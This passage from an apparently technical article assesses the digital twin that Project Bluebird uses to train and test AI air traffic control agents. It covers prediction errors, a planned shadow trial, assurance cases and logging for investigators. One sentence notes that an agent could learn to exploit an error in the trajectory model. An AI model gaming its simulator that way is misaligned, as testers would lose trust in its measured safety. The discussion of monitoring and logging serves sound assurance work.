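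Small differences in drag matter. Without the corrections, a 60-tonne airliner with an airspeed of 200 metres per second and drag 30,000 newtons greater than thrust descends at about 2,000 feet per minute. If a random draw adds 3,000 newtons of drag, it descends at about 2,200 feet per minute. After five minutes it is 1,000 feet lower than it would be without the added drag, which is the whole vertical separation minimum.

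### How closely the twin matches real flights

The team compared the twin's best predictions with a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in this airspace:

| Average error | Twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 16.77 | 22.95 |
| Rate of descent (feet per minute) | 566 | 1,009 |

The twin is clearly better than BADA, but an error of 566 feet per minute lasting two minutes would put the aircraft more than 1,100 feet from its predicted height. An agent therefore can't tell from a single predicted path whether a descending aircraft will clear crossing traffic several minutes ahead, and has to allow for the whole range of possible descents.

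The test week began on 1 July 2019. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, give July to September 2019 as the training period for the twin's trajectory model. Unless the team excluded that week from training, the model may have been trained on some of the test flights. The effect may be small, because an average over many flights is hard to overfit. A week from a later year would still be a fairer test, and would also show whether airline procedures have changed since.

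The team also checked whether the random descents vary as much as real ones. For the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 0.158, which means the share of simulated flights that had finished descending by any given time differed from the real share by at most 15.8 percentage points. The Wasserstein distance, the average shift needed to turn one distribution into the other, was 31.8 seconds.

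Nobody has set a pass mark for these figures. For now, Keane and colleagues judge their model by whether the distributions look alike and whether it improves on earlier versions. They also propose checking whether 95% of real flights fall inside the twin's 95% range, which would be more useful. The flights that matter most for safety are those outside that range, such as one that descends unusually slowly and ends up in the path of another aircraft.

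The twin also reproduces the 31 practice exercises from NATS's controller training, the basis of the exam for software agents. Its average position errors were well below the instructors' limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet. But individual errors can be much larger than the average, and if two aircraft are each misplaced by 2.5 miles, a separation of 5 miles could be reduced to zero.

Keane and colleagues organise such evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that links a main claim to the evidence for it. Their main claim is that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents. They support it with separate arguments about the incoming data, the replay, the trajectory model and the connection to the agents, so that an error can be traced to the part that caused it.

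The work has found that the source data sometimes record "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The team corrects this by using radar to see how long the pilot waited. The twin can't yet simulate holding patterns, and it treats an instruction to fly faster than a given speed as an instruction to fly at exactly that speed.

Keane and colleagues don't yet claim that the twin has met the standard. Their assurance case covers the twin's accuracy and realism, not the safety of any agent. They assume that the twin and an agent can have separate assurance cases, but warn that the two together might behave in ways that neither case covers. For example, an agent could learn to exploit an error in the trajectory model.

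### The planned shadow trial

Shadow operation is an established way to test conventional tools. SESAR JU's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* lists a shadow mode trial among the tests of new aids for controllers. Bluebird plans to go further by having its agent control a whole sector inside the twin.

Karp and Iannotta described the plan in the magazine *Aerospace America*. In 2026, an agent would receive live traffic data and send instructions to digital copies of the aircraft. The researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty. Data would flow only out of the operations room, behind firewalls, so the agent could not affect real aircraft. The team had not decided which of its several agents to use, so the trial may not test a learned model.

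In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the London Middle sector, from 20,000 to 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the sector above. The Alan Turing Institute called the results "promising" in an article that gives no figures. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues reported that the project had recently gained access to live data and was still developing the twin's ability to use them. NATS describes the project's aims on its website but reports no results from a live trial, and we know of none published elsewhere.

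When results appear, they will need careful interpretation, because once the agent gives a different instruction from the controller, simulated aircraft are being compared with real ones. If the agent's traffic arrives earlier, the agent may have done better, or the twin's aircraft may fly too fast. The team could separate these explanations by also running the controllers' real instructions through the simulator, which the twin already supports. Both sets of instructions could then be tested with the same simulated aircraft and winds.

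A shadow trial is also a slow way to look for rare failures. Observing one sector around the clock for 90 days gives 2,160 hours of data. Even if no loss of separation occurs in that time, the true rate could still be about one every 720 hours. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times normal speed, so it could cover the same number of hours in less than two days.

Live operation has the advantage of testing the data feed, where a radar position may arrive late or a flight plan may be out of date. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, the Turing Institute teaching case, warns that the agent's advice could become unreliable without any obvious sign to the controller. Keane and colleagues propose monitoring the age of the data and alerting agents when traffic falls outside the conditions the twin was built for. Ideally, the twin and the agent would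 complete their exchange within one six-second radar update.

The wind data also differ. For recorded traffic, the twin uses a reconstruction that combines forecasts with later observations, whereas during live operation it has only the forecast. An agent that handles recorded traffic well may have benefited from more accurate wind data than any controller could have had at the time.

### What an investigator would need

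If a model gives bad advice, an investigator will want to run it again on exactly the same inputs, so the live system has to save each input as the model received it. An archive of radar tracks isn't enough, because live and archived data pass through different software and may contain different winds.

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, as Keane and colleagues summarise it, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says logs should cover the whole run, contain everything needed to identify deviations, and be easy to retrieve for those who need them. The guidance covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them as a team. Keane and colleagues place Bluebird's agents between Level 2 and Level 3 (more advanced automation), so the guidance may not cover everything they do.

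*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Building Trust in AI* (CAP 2970) as covering transparency, explainability and human oversight, but as incomplete guidance for learned agents. In the teaching case's hypothetical supervised trial, the team records every recommendation and the controller's response, along with the policy version, the origin of its training data and the reasons for its reward design.

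For a model like D2MAV-A, a log from which an investigator could reconstruct a decision would need:

- the complete list of inputs, with the time each one was measured and the time it arrived;
- the exact version of the network and of any software that changes its inputs or outputs, such as a safety filter or the stacking of small turns;
- the probability of every action, the action chosen, and the random seed if the software chose by chance;
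- any warning from a runtime monitor;
- what appeared on the controller's screen, including the explanation, and what the controller did next.

An investigator who has the inputs and the network can compute saliency scores months later. The displayed explanation needs to be logged separately, because an explanation from a surrogate tree may have been for a different action from the model's.

Storing a model's inputs takes little space. D2MAV-A with six intruders has 47 inputs, or 188 bytes at four bytes each. Thirty aircraft, each with a decision every 12 seconds, would produce about 41 megabytes of inputs a day.

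Even a complete log of a supervised trial would still have the problem of interventions. The controller would follow some recommendations and reject others, so the log would include outcomes only for advice the controller had judged acceptable. To estimate how the model would perform alone, the trial team would have to simulate what would have happened had the controller followed each rejected recommendation.
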